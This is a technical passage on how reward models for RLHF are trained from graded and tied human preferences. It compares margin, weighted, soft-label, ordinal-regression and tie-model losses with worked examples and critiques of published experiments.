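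*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that, on ambiguous pairs, soft labels didn't help the reward model tell similar responses apart, whereas a margin helped slightly. The researchers then used a margin for all their data. The result roughly follows from the formulas, since a soft label keeps the two scores close together and a margin pushes them apart. Which is better depends on whether the small difference between the responses is real. In the same experiments, soft labels did make reward models less prone to learn from incorrect and ambiguous preferences.

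The cap can also be too low. Go back to the 75% case, with everyone saying "slightly better" and p = 0.75. People who prefer A contribute a label of 0.75 and people who prefer B contribute 0.25. The average label is

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625,

and the best gap is only 0.51. The loss has counted the disagreement twice, once in the split between the two camps and once more in the softness of each label.

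The table compares the cases, using a margin of 1, a weight of 1 and a soft label of 0.75 for "slightly better", and a margin of 3, a weight of 3 and a soft label of 0.95 for the top grade. The percentages are the preference probabilities that each reward gap implies under the Bradley-Terry model.

| Loss | One person: "A is slightly better" | 75% "A is slightly better", 25% "B is slightly better" | 75% "A is slightly better", 25% "B is much better" |
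|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No finite gap | 1.10 (75%) | 1.10 (75%) |
| Margin | No finite gap | 1.78 (86%) | 1.71 (85%) |
| Weights | No finite gap | 1.10 (75%) | 0 (50%) |
| Soft labels | 1.10 (75%) | 0.51 (62.5%) | 0.30 (57.5%) |

With the margin loss, strong preferences among the minority have little effect on training. When the reward model scores A above B, the loss for the minority who chose B is already close to its steepest, so a larger margin can't make it much steeper.

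These differences carry over into reinforcement learning. With a penalty strength of β = 1, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by 5.9 under the margin loss in the middle column, by 3 under the plain or weighted loss, and by 1.7 under soft labels.

### A direct comparison

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with each of the hand-set losses. Their average scores on RewardBench were:

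| Training data | Model | Margin | Weights | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% |

Weights score highest in three of the six rows, soft labels in two and margins in one. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, margins score highest in three, weights in two and soft labels in one. Differences of up to 10 points with no pattern suggest that the choice of model and random variation between training runs matter at least as much as the choice of loss. The comparison also leaves out the plain loss, so it can't show whether any of the three methods improves on it. The models went through the data eight times,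 although Wang and colleagues had found that more than one pass led to overfitting.

Afsharrad and colleagues argue that none of the three losses comes from a model of how people assign grades, and that a developer has to choose the numbers again whenever the scale changes. They propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data. Their objection is convincing for margins and weights. Soft labels do have such a model, from Liu and colleagues, but it is unclear whether people behave the way it assumes.

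### When a soft label is right on average

Liu and colleagues start from the share of the population that prefers the first response, which they call the oracle value. For the leap-year pair it is 0.75. An annotator is a random draw from the population and gives a label Z between 0 and 1. Their one assumption is that labels are unbiased:

E[Z | prompt and both responses] = the oracle value.

The assumption allows individual labels to be far off as long as they average to the share of people who prefer A. Binary choices always meet this condition, because if 75% of people choose A, the average of the ones and zeros is 0.75. The assumption extends this to graded scales by requiring that extra options not shift the average. Liu and colleagues compare it to a competition reported by Francis Galton, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the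 ox weighed 1,198.

Labels of this kind are always possible if the scale runs from 0 to 1. For example, if the oracle value is 0.8 and the only labels available are 0, 0.5 and 1, assigning 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6 gives an average of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. In general, for a value z between a lower label a and a higher label b, assigning b with probability (z − a)/(b − a) and a otherwise gives an average of z. Liu and colleagues prove that every unbiased way of labelling a pair is a mixture of such two-label schemes.

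Because the soft-label loss is linear in the label, any given reward model has the same average loss under every unbiased scale. The choice of scale would therefore make no difference with unlimited data, but it can with limited data because coarse labels are noisier. At an oracle value of 0.8, binary labels have a variance of 0.16, the three-level labels above have a variance of 0.06, and a label of exactly 0.8 would have none.

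Liu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit noise. Take n pairs and attach a random sign ε, either +1 or −1, to the loss on each. Then look for the model whose losses line up best with the signs:

Rad = E[ max over models of (1/n)·Σ ε_i·loss_i ].

If some model in the class can match almost any pattern of signs, the class is flexible enough to fit noise. The proof that finer labels lower this number has three steps:

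1. For a fixed model and fixed signs, the sum is linear in the labels.
2. The maximum of many linear functions is convex, meaning that it curves upwards.
3. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function's average over noisy inputs is at least as large as its value at the average input. A coarse label is a fine label plus random rounding that averages to zero, so the coarse labels give a complexity at least as high.

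The complexity appears in a standard bound on how much worse a model can do on new pairs than on its training pairs, so a lower value means a better guarantee. The same argument covers DPO. The theorem guarantees that any unbiased graded scale is at least as good as a binary one, but the improvement can be zero. A graded scale with more levels can also do worse than one with fewer. For a pair that splits people evenly, the three-level scale 0, 0.5, 1 can give 0.5 every time, while the four-level scale 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 has to mix labels on either side of 0.5.

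### A test with simulated labels

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues labelled the same pairs on several scales. They used a strong existing reward model with 27 billion parameters to score every response in a public dataset of about 77,000 comparisons. They divided each pair's reward gap by 20/3, converted the result into a probability and treated that as the oracle value. From these values they drew binary labels, three-level labels (0, 0.5, 1) and five-level labels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1), using the two-label scheme. They trained two small models five times on each kind of label. The table gives average accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

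| Labels | Llama 1B, same dataset | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same dataset | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

The scale hardly matters on the original dataset. On RewardBench, most of the benefit comes from adding a middle option. Going from two levels to three adds about 3.5 points for both models, while going from three to five adds 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma.

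The experiment supports the mathematics but can't test the assumption about people, because a reward model simulated the labels and the sampling scheme ensured they were unbiased. The size of the benefit also depends on the divisor of 20/3. Without it, the larger model's probabilities were mostly close to 1, so binary labels would have had little noise to remove. Liu and colleagues chose the divisor so that the most common probabilities fell between 0.6 and 0.7, which they thought closer to real disagreement. At 0.65, a binary label contradicts the larger model's own preference 35% of the time, so the binary baseline had to learn from very noisy labels.

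They also repeated the Llama experiment with a hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred response outscores the other by a set amount. Three levels then beat two by only 0.4 points on RewardBench, less than the variation between runs.

### Two meanings of "slightly better"

Whether real grades are unbiased depends on what people mean by them. "A is slightly better" could be a forecast that about 75% of people would choose A, or it could describe the size of the difference one person sees.

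If the grade is a forecast, someone who personally prefers B should still answer "A is slightly better" for the leap-year pair. Everyone who forecasts well gives the label 0.75, so the average is 0.75 and the best gap is 1.10, which is correct. If people report their own preferences instead, those who prefer B give 0.25, the average falls to 0.625, and the assumption fails. When everyone reports a personal preference of the same strength, only a label of 1 for the preferred response gives the correct average, and using that label is equivalent to using the plain loss.

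The share of people who prefer an answer can also differ from how strongly they prefer it when they agree about something small. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, perhaps 98% of people would choose the clean one, and nearly all of them would call it slightly better. The Bradley-Terry gap for a 98% preference is 3.9, but a soft label of 0.75 holds it at 1.10 or below. The larger gap isn't obviously better, because a typo matters little and a developer may not want reinforcement learning to treat it like a serious error. The smaller gap may be a good estimate of how much people care, though it underestimates how many of them agree.

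Annotation guidelines don't always separate the two meanings. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to use "slightly better" when the difference was minor "or a matter of personal preference". That grade therefore covers both small differences that everybody may see and differences that divide people. The guidelines also told annotators to prefer the shorter response when everything else was equal. If they all follow that rule, they will agree almost unanimously on a difference that hardly matters. "Much better" was for cases such as a correct answer paired with an incorrect one. These grades describe kinds of flaws rather than a share of the population.

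In practice, strength and agreement tend to go together. Meta's reward model without margins matched the annotators' choice on 79% of "significantly better" pairs and 60% of "slightly better" ones, so stronger preferences were at least more predictable. But *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) treats agreement between annotators as only a noisy clue to the strength of a preference, because other factors can distort it. The method uses only the order of such clues within groups of similar comparisons, such as those judged by one person, so it doesn't assign a fixed number to each grade.

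Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response and "slightly worse" means 25% would. This would remove the ambiguity by making every grade a forecast, but annotators would have to predict the opinions of people they never meet. They may assume that others share their tastes, and averaging won't remove a mistake they all make. The crowd at the ox competition, by contrast, was guessing a weight that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. Near the ends of the scale, errors also pull the average towards the middle. When 99% of people prefer a response, for example, a forecast can be much too low but only slightly too high. If soft labels stop at 0.95, their average can't reach 0.99.

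A more serious objection is that the forecast wording can reward wrong answers to factual questions. Suppose a response states confidently that every fourth year is a leap year, and most readers believe it. An annotator who knows the rule about century years would have to forecast that the wrong answer will be popular, and training would reward it. Asked for a personal judgment, the same annotator would mark it down. The forecast wording therefore suits questions of taste, where the developer wants to learn the population's opinion, much better than questions with a correct answer.

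For questions of taste, a developer could check the graded labels on a small sample of pairs by asking 50 people for a binary choice on each pair and comparing the share who choose A with the average graded label from a separate group. With 50 people, that share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points when the true split is 75 to 25. If pairs with an average label of 0.75 split 90 to 10, the grades would be measuring something other than agreement, and soft labels based on them would make the reward model underconfident.

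## Learning the boundaries between answer categories

A developer who uses margins, weights or soft labels decides in advance how much "slightly better" should count. Ordinal regression instead estimates this from the annotators' answers while fitting the scores. Statisticians have used it for decades on ordered answers such as star ratings. According to *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), Agresti extended the Bradley-Terry model to graded comparisons in 1992. Afsharrad and colleagues have applied ordinal regression to reward models.

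### From a gap to an answer

The model assumes that an annotator perceives the reward gap Δ imperfectly, as Δ plus a random error, and reports the category that the perceived gap falls into. Thresholds mark where one category ends and the next begins. If the error follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal), the perceived gap lands below a threshold ζ with probability σ(ζ − Δ). An answer whose category runs from a to b therefore has probability

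P = σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ).

This is the ordered logit model. The top category has no upper limit, so its first term is 1, and the bottom category has no lower limit, so its second term is 0.

Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and response A scores 1 point higher than response B. A label of +3 means A is much better, which is the reverse of HelpSteer's published numbering.

| Answer | Perceived gap | Calculation | Probability |
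|---|---|---|---|
| A is much better (+3) | Above 3 | 1 − σ(2) | 11.9% |
| A is better (+2) | 1.5 to 3 | σ(2) − σ(0.5) | 25.8% |
| A is slightly better (+1) | 0.5 to 1.5 | σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) | 24.5% |
| Tie (0) | −0.5 to 0.5 | σ(−0.5) − σ(−1.5) | 19.5% |
| B is slightly better (−1) | −1.5 to −0.5 | σ(−1.5) − σ(−2.5) | 10.7% |
| B is better (−2) | −3 to −1.5 | σ(−2.5) − σ(−4) | 5.8% |
| B is much better (−3) | Below −3 | σ(−4) | 1.8% |

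If the form has no tie option, the two thresholds nearest 0 merge at 0. The probability that a rater prefers A, by any degree, is then σ(Δ), as in the Bradley-Terry model.

In the table, stronger answers are more reliable evidence of which response is better. "Much better" favours A over B by 6.6 to 1, and "slightly better" by only 2.3 to 1. Xu and colleagues study a model in which these odds are the same at every strength, so the grade gives no information about the size of the gap. They prove that, under this assumption and with enough comparisons, a simple counting method ranks items more accurately if it ignores the grades and counts only the winners. The proof is sound, but the assumption doesn't seem to fit preference data, since both the Llama 2 results and the small three-day repeat test suggest that stronger grades go with larger gaps.

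The ordered logit model also makes the doubtful assumption that the error is equally large for every pair. With the thresholds above, no pair can get more than 24.5% "slightly better" answers, whatever its gap. But nearly everyone might choose "slightly better" when two responses differ only by a typo. Moving the thresholds further apart would allow such agreement, but the same thresholds also apply to pairs that divide people.

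### What one answer does to the gap

The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the answer that the annotator gave. For "A is much better", this is

−log(1 − σ(3 − Δ)) = −log σ(Δ − 3),

which is exactly Llama 2's margin loss with a margin of 3. A single answer in the top category therefore still has no finite best gap.

Answers in the middle of the scale do have one. Their probability can be factored:

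σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ) = σ(Δ − a) · σ(b − Δ) · (1 − e^(−(b − a))).

After taking logarithms, the loss has three terms: a margin loss that pushes the gap above a, a mirror-image loss that pushes it below b, and a term that depends only on the width of the category. The first two balance at the category's midpoint, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 2.25 for "better". If the reward model gives A a lead of 3 and the annotator says "slightly better", the loss has a slope of +0.74, so training narrows the gap. With Llama 2's margin of 1 for the same answer, the slope is −0.12, so training widens the gap further. The width term grows without limit as a category narrows, which keeps the thresholds around any category in use from merging.

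When annotators disagree, the best gap depends on the thresholds. Suppose again that 75% say "A is slightly better" and 25% say "B is slightly better". With thresholds fixed at the values above, the best gap is about 0.55, close to the 0.51 from soft labels. But if the thresholds were learned and every pair in the dataset received only these two answers, training would shrink the tie category to nothing and move the outer thresholds far away. The best gap would then return to 1.10, the Bradley-Terry value for a 75% preference.

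### A loss that counts every threshold

Rennie and Srebro, in *Loss Functions for Preference Levels*, proposed a different loss, which turns each answer into a yes-or-no question about every threshold. "A is slightly better" means that the gap is above −3, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and below 1.5 and 3. The all-threshold loss adds up one logistic term for each:

L = Σ −log σ(Δ − ζ) over thresholds below the category + Σ −log σ(ζ − Δ) over thresholds above it.

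The all-threshold loss differs from the ordered logit loss mainly in how it treats large mistakes. If the reward model puts A behind by 5 and the annotator says "A is slightly better", the gap is on the wrong side of four thresholds. The slope is −3.8 under the all-threshold loss and −1.0 under ordered logit. The all-threshold loss therefore suits a developer who wants to minimise how many levels a prediction is off by. *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods* (2014) shows that the best prediction by that measure is the median answer. On movie ratings, Rennie and Srebro found that the all-threshold loss gave much smaller errors than treating the ratings as unrelated classes or as plain numbers.

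### Fixing the scale and the order

Learning scores and thresholds together creates a problem of scale. If the score gap is 1 and "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, that category has a probability of 24.5%. Doubling the gap and both thresholds raises this to 46%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99%, because the annotator's error stays the same size. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair's gap already lies in the right category, scaling up the scores and thresholds always lowers the loss, under both ordered logit and the all-threshold loss. Pairs in the wrong category counteract this, since their loss eventually grows with the scale, but a large network that goes through the data many times can fit most pairs. In the paper's experiments, the thresholds kept growing.

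They add λ·Σζ² to the loss to penalize large thresholds. This also limits the scores, since most gaps have to stay between thresholds. The penalty doesn't directly limit the gaps for pairs in the top category, but in practice the scores levelled off. Values of λ from 0.1 to 5 worked, and the best value varied with the model and dataset. The developer therefore sets one number by hand instead of several, and that number also affects reinforcement learning, which depends on the size of the gaps.

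To keep the thresholds in order, the researchers build each one from the one below it:

ζ₁ = e^(α₁), ζ₂ = ζ₁ + e^(α₂), ζ₃ = ζ₂ + e^(α₃).

Exponentials are always positive, so training can adjust the α values freely. Thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 correspond to α values of −0.69, 0 and 0.41. The all-threshold loss may not need this technique. *New Approaches to Support Vector Ordinal Regression* (Chu and Keerthi, 2005) proved that a closely related loss produces correctly ordered thresholds without any constraint.

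In the symmetric version, the negative thresholds mirror the positive ones, which leaves three to learn instead of six. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that symmetry must hold under ordered logit if swapping the two responses reverses the answers. They suggest that loss aversion or negativity bias might break it, since people may be more cautious about strong praise than strong criticism. That explanation is hard to apply to comparisons, because "A is much better than B" both praises one response and criticises the other. A preference for whichever response comes first is a more likely cause of asymmetry, and developers can cancel it out by randomising the order.

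### Results on HelpSteer

Afsharrad and colleagues tested three versions: ordered logit with symmetric thresholds, ordered logit with asymmetric thresholds, and the all-threshold loss with asymmetric thresholds. They used the same Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models and the same two datasets as in their tests of hand-set losses. The table compares the symmetric version with the best hand-set loss in each case.

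| Training data | Model | RewardBench: symmetric | RewardBench: best hand-set loss | RM-Bench: symmetric | RM-Bench: best hand-set loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 84.3% | 80.2% (margin) | 65.1% | 65.7% (margin) |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 77.9% | 80.0% (weights) | 64.7% | 63.0% (weights) |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8% | 80.7% (soft labels) | 63.7% | 62.7% (soft labels) |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 80.7% | 80.5% (soft labels) | 67.6% | 67.3% (weights) |
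| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 74.9% | 75.6% (weights) | 60.1% | 62.0% (margin) |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 76.4% | 73.0% (weights) | 61.5% | 60.9% (margin) |

The symmetric version has the best overall score of all six methods in 7 of the 12 cases. Its average over the 12 is 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for weights, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels. A developer who could pick the best hand-set loss in each case would do almost as well. In a separate comparison on one model, the symmetric version also made fewer and smaller errors than the plain loss.

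Learning the thresholds doesn't explain the advantage by itself, because the other two versions also learn them. They averaged 67.6% (asymmetric ordered logit) and 68.0% (all-threshold), below both margins and weights. Afsharrad and colleagues take the symmetric version's lead over the asymmetric one as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. But if preferences were symmetric, the asymmetric version should learn nearly symmetric thresholds and score about the same. Three extra numbers in a model with billions of parameters are unlikely to lower the score by 3.5 points through overfitting. Unstable training seems a better explanation, especially as the thresholds sometimes jumped suddenly and the researchers excluded models saved during those periods.

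The all-threshold results may also be too low. The formula printed in the paper gives a tie and "A is slightly better" the same loss, which looks like an indexing error. It is unclear whether the training code has the same error.

### Predicting the exact answer

A reward model with thresholds can also predict which category an annotator will choose. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the symmetric version with reward models that were trained on hand-set losses and given thresholds afterward. The table gives results for Llama on 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2.

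| Method | Exact category | Within one level | Within two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, thresholds learned during training | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
| Margin, thresholds added afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft labels, thresholds added afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Weights, thresholds added afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |

The paper's main text also reports much higher accuracy, about 55% exact and 85% within one level, but according to its appendix, those figures come from validation pairs in HelpSteer3, a different dataset. Overfitting probably lowered the HelpSteer2 result, since the same method predicted 60.2% of the training labels exactly.

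Exact match is a demanding standard, since in the worked example even someone who knew the true gap and thresholds would guess a single annotator's answer correctly only 26% of the time. The paper treats the most likely answer and the category containing the gap as the same, but they can differ. In the example, the gap of 1 lies in the "slightly better" category, but the most likely answer is "better" because that category is wider.

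The researchers conclude that adding thresholds afterwards can't match learning them during training, but their baselines are too weak to show this. Picking one of the seven categories at random would be exactly right 14.3% of the time, more often than two of the three baselines. The baselines' thresholds came from the gaps on pairs that the reward models had already seen five times. The margin model was within two levels on 95.7% of its training pairs but only 59.6% of test pairs, so its gaps on training pairs didn't predict those on new pairs well. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would be a fairer test and would take little extra work.

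### What the noise tests measure

Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the HelpSteer2 labels and retrained the symmetric version on Llama. They first moved labels one level up or down at random. With every label moved, the RewardBench score was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. They call this "systematic shift noise" and say that the thresholds absorb the bias. But the shifts go in both directions equally often, so there is little bias to absorb. The shifts also never turn a preference for A into a preference for B. Since blurring the strength of every preference didn't lower the score, fine grades probably add little to RewardBench performance.

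These runs also give an idea of how much scores vary by chance. The run with 75% of the labels moved scored 80.8%, nearly four points below the run with all labels moved. More noise is unlikely to have helped, so differences of this size can probably arise between similar runs. The symmetric version's average lead over weights is less than two points, and each setting had only one run, so that lead may also be due to chance.

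Replacing labels with random ones did more damage. The RewardBench score fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half and 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them. The decline is fairly gradual, but it doesn't show that thresholds make training more robust, because there is no same test on a plain loss to compare it with.

### Annotators with different thresholds

All of these experiments use the same thresholds for everyone. Rennie and Srebro suggested learning separate thresholds for each user, because people use rating scales differently. Suppose one annotator has thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and a more emphatic one has thresholds half as large. At a gap of 1, the first says "A is much better" 12% of the time and the second 38%. If the two judge different pairs, a model with shared thresholds will treat some of the second annotator's emphasis as larger gaps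 in quality.

Six thresholds per person would be too many for most datasets. For example, HelpSteer3's annotators averaged roughly 20 to 30 judgments each. It would be more practical to share one set of thresholds and learn one number per person that stretches or shrinks it. This requires individual answers with annotator identities, whereas the usual HelpSteer labels are averages over several people.

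Research on ratings more often uses a number that shifts the thresholds. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, studied ratings of hateful comments with a model from the Rasch tradition of measurement:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

P_k is the probability of answer k, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard the survey question is to endorse, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for answer k. A severe rater needs more evidence before giving a high rating. In a comparison, the same kind of shift would mean favouring the first or second response, so it can represent a bias towards one position but not a tendency to exaggerate.

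Their results also show that agreement doesn't prove that a scale works. Nine language models rated the comments and agreed closely on whether a comment called for violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758). Yet the thresholds for that question were out of order, which in this model means that some middle answer is never the most likely one. A reward model that forces its thresholds into order would hide this failure. The developer might see only an unusually narrow category, and could then consider merging it with its neighbour.

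*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) points out that some people may also use only the ends of a scale or mostly give the same few answers. They can still be very good at telling which response is better. Kaufmann and colleagues' ResponseRank method needs no thresholds, because it uses only how one person's comparisons rank by strength of preference. Training favours reward gaps in the same order, with a fixed value of 0 at the bottom of the list so that it also favours a higher reward for the preferred response in every pair. In simulations that used response times as the clue to strength, ResponseRank matched a plain Bradley-Terry model while using 61% to 83% as much data. But it can't learn from the grades of someone who gives every pair the same grade.

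### Predicting a distribution of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the ordered categories in the reward model's output instead of the annotator's answer. The model reads one response and gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, taken from a language model's probabilities for those digits. It can learn from ordinary binary choices. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn independently for B:

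P(A beats B) = Σ_s P(A gets s) · P(B gets less than s).

If A is equally likely to get 6 or 7, and B is equally likely to get 5 or 6, A is rated higher in three of the four combinations and ties in the fourth, so the probability that A is rated higher is 75%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. A single choice of A still pushes the two responses' ratings as far apart as possible, but the ratings can't go beyond 1 and 9. To get one score for a response, the researchers average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Using the most likely rating instead produced many ties and lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%.

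A distribution can also represent a response that most people like and some dislike, by giving probability to both high and low ratings. But pairwise choices alone may not reveal such a split.

To tie the ratings to actual quality, the researchers added labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" for individual responses and trained the model to put its probability on ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. These boundaries are again set by hand, though annotators can at least describe what a good response is.

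Switching from this loss to the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered benchmark results by 1.1% to 2.1%. The difference is modest, but the comparison is cleaner than most because only the loss changed. The quality labels changed the overall average on general benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, depending on model size. The researchers suspect that these mixed results are due to the labels, which came mostly from an AI with simple manual corrections.

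On role-play, where the labelling was more careful, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.3% with the Bradley-Terry loss, 67.9% with an added margin, 68.1% with the distribution and 70.2% with the distribution and quality labels. Some of the tests in that average measure whether the top-scoring response is good and the lowest-scoring one bad, which the model learns directly from the quality labels. The distribution alone scored only 0.2 points higher than the margin, so most of the gain over the margin came from asking people how good each response was.

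## Ties between responses

A tie here means that an annotator judged two responses equal, not that the annotator was unsure or that annotators were evenly split. On the seven-level scale, a tie is the middle category. Many simpler forms offer only three answers: A is better, B is better, or they are about equal. Developers can drop tied pairs, pick a winner at random, train the predicted preference towards 50%, or use a model that gives ties their own probability. This choice also affects pairs that aren't evenly matched, because some annotators will call a tie even when one response is somewhat better.

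### Two models of a tie

Statisticians worked out how to model ties long before language models existed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trace the two standard models. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that a judge's perception may not be sharp enough to detect a small difference, so the judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below some threshold. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, their model gives

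P(A wins) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + λ·e^(r_B)),

where λ is at least 1 and a larger λ means more ties. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives 1/(1 + λe^(−Δ)), which is σ(Δ − log λ). B wins with probability σ(−Δ − log λ), and a tie gets what is left:

P(tie) = σ(log λ − Δ) − σ(−log λ − Δ).

This is the ordered logit model with three answers and thresholds at ±log λ. When λ = 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equally good responses tie with probability (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), which is 1/3 when λ = 2. Chen and colleagues set λ to 3, which gives a probability of 1/2, and *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, uses 5, which gives 2/3.

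Davidson's 1970 model starts from a different requirement, the choice axiom of the psychologist Luce. It requires the odds of A winning against B winning to be e^Δ, as in the Bradley-Terry model, however many ties there are. Rao and Kupper's model doesn't satisfy this. Davidson also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which leads to

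P(A wins) = e^(Δ/2) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + 2ν),

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + 2ν).

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. The table uses a Rao-Kupper threshold of 1 (λ ≈ 2.72) and ν ≈ 0.86, chosen so that both models give the same share of ties at a gap of 0.

| True gap | Ties under Rao-Kupper | Ties under Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 22% | 36% |
| 4 | 4% | 19% |

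When one response is far better than the other, ties remain fairly common under Davidson's model but almost vanish under Rao and Kupper's. A developer with many judgments per pair could use this difference to check which model fits. If annotators still call a tie one time in five on pairs where all the other judgments favor the same response, perhaps because some annotators only skim, Davidson's model describes them better.

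### What each treatment does to the reward gap

Suppose people call a tie whenever the perceived gap is below 1 in either direction, and the true gap is 0.5. Under Rao and Kupper's model, 37.75% of answers favour A, 18.24% favour B and 44% are ties. If the developer drops the ties, the remaining answers favour A by 37.75/18.24 ≈ 2.07 to 1, and the Bradley-Terry loss fits a gap of log 2.07 ≈ 0.73. For a true gap of 2, the remaining answers favour A by 15.4 to 1, and the estimate is 2.74. With a threshold of c, the estimate is

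log[(1 + e^(c+Δ)) / (1 + e^(c−Δ))],

which is too large by at most c. The bias arises because B wins only if an annotator's error is large enough to turn A's lead into a perceived lead of more than 1 for B. Smaller errors in B's favour end up as ties. Once those are gone, people look more unanimous than they were.

Under Davidson's model, dropping ties causes no bias, because the model sets the odds among the remaining judgments to e^Δ. So whether dropping ties is safe depends on why people declare them.

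Flipping a coin has the opposite effect, because half of the ties go to A and half to B, which dilutes the real preferences. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) proved in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that under Rao and Kupper's model the estimated gap is always too small, by at most log((1 + λ²)/(2λ)), or 0.43 for a threshold of 1. Training towards 0.5 leads to the same gap as flipping a coin, since the average loss is the same, but it avoids the noise from the flips.

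| Treatment | Rao-Kupper, true gap 0.5 | Rao-Kupper, true gap 2 | Davidson, true gap 0.5 | Davidson, true gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 0.73 | 2.74 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Flip a coin, or train towards 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| Use the matching tie model | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

With β = 1 and the true reward gap of 2, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by 7.4. If annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model, this factor rises to 15.4 when the developer drops ties and falls to 5.3 when the developer breaks them by coin flip.

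*EditReward* (2025), on image editing, covers ties in which one edited image follows the instruction better and the other looks better. It turns each such tie into two training pairs, one with each image as the winner. If both pairs train the same score, their combined loss is −log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ), which is twice the loss for a target of 0.5.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also apply their proof to ordinary binary datasets. They assume that annotators without a tie option pick at random when they see no real difference, and they propose a correction that widens the fitted gaps. But annotators might instead follow a slight preference that they would have reported as a tie if they could. Their choices would then follow the Bradley-Terry model and need no correction. Omitting the tie option, as HelpSteer2-Preference did, may therefore be harmless, even though breaking declared ties at random isn't. A developer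 could check this by asking people who have just declared a tie to pick a winner. If their picks favour the response that other annotators prefer, they aren't choosing at random.

### Early experiments with tied pairs

The two 2024 papers also tested tie models in DPO, though neither used ties declared by people. Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries, they used a DPO-trained model to find the closest pair for each prompt.

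Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO, with the marginally better response as the winner, made translations and summaries worse and kept the trained model closer to its starting point. Adding the same pairs with either tie model did not reduce quality. This supports the common practice of dropping ties when the only alternative is to treat them as wins. The translation results are somewhat circular, though, because the researchers used BLEURT both to label the pairs and to evaluate the results.

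Liu, Ge and Zhu had two large language models label ties in Anthropic's dataset of over 160,000 comparisons. One labeled 847 pairs as ties and the other 3,553, so their thresholds for "equally good" were very different. The researchers then compared DPO with a Rao-Kupper version on training sets with different shares of ties. The Rao-Kupper version's win rate rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when every pair was a tie.

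That last result is only weak evidence for collecting ties. In DPO, the implied reward gap between any two responses is zero before training starts, and the loss on a tie has zero slope when the gap is zero. Training only on ties should therefore leave the model unchanged. The comparison shows that an almost unchanged model beat one trained on nearly arbitrary winners, which is a reason not to treat ties as wins.

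The correction for binary data raised a small model's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4% at the best of three settings. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/240, so the test set may have had as few as 240 pairs. In that case, the corrected model judged only 17 more pairs correctly.

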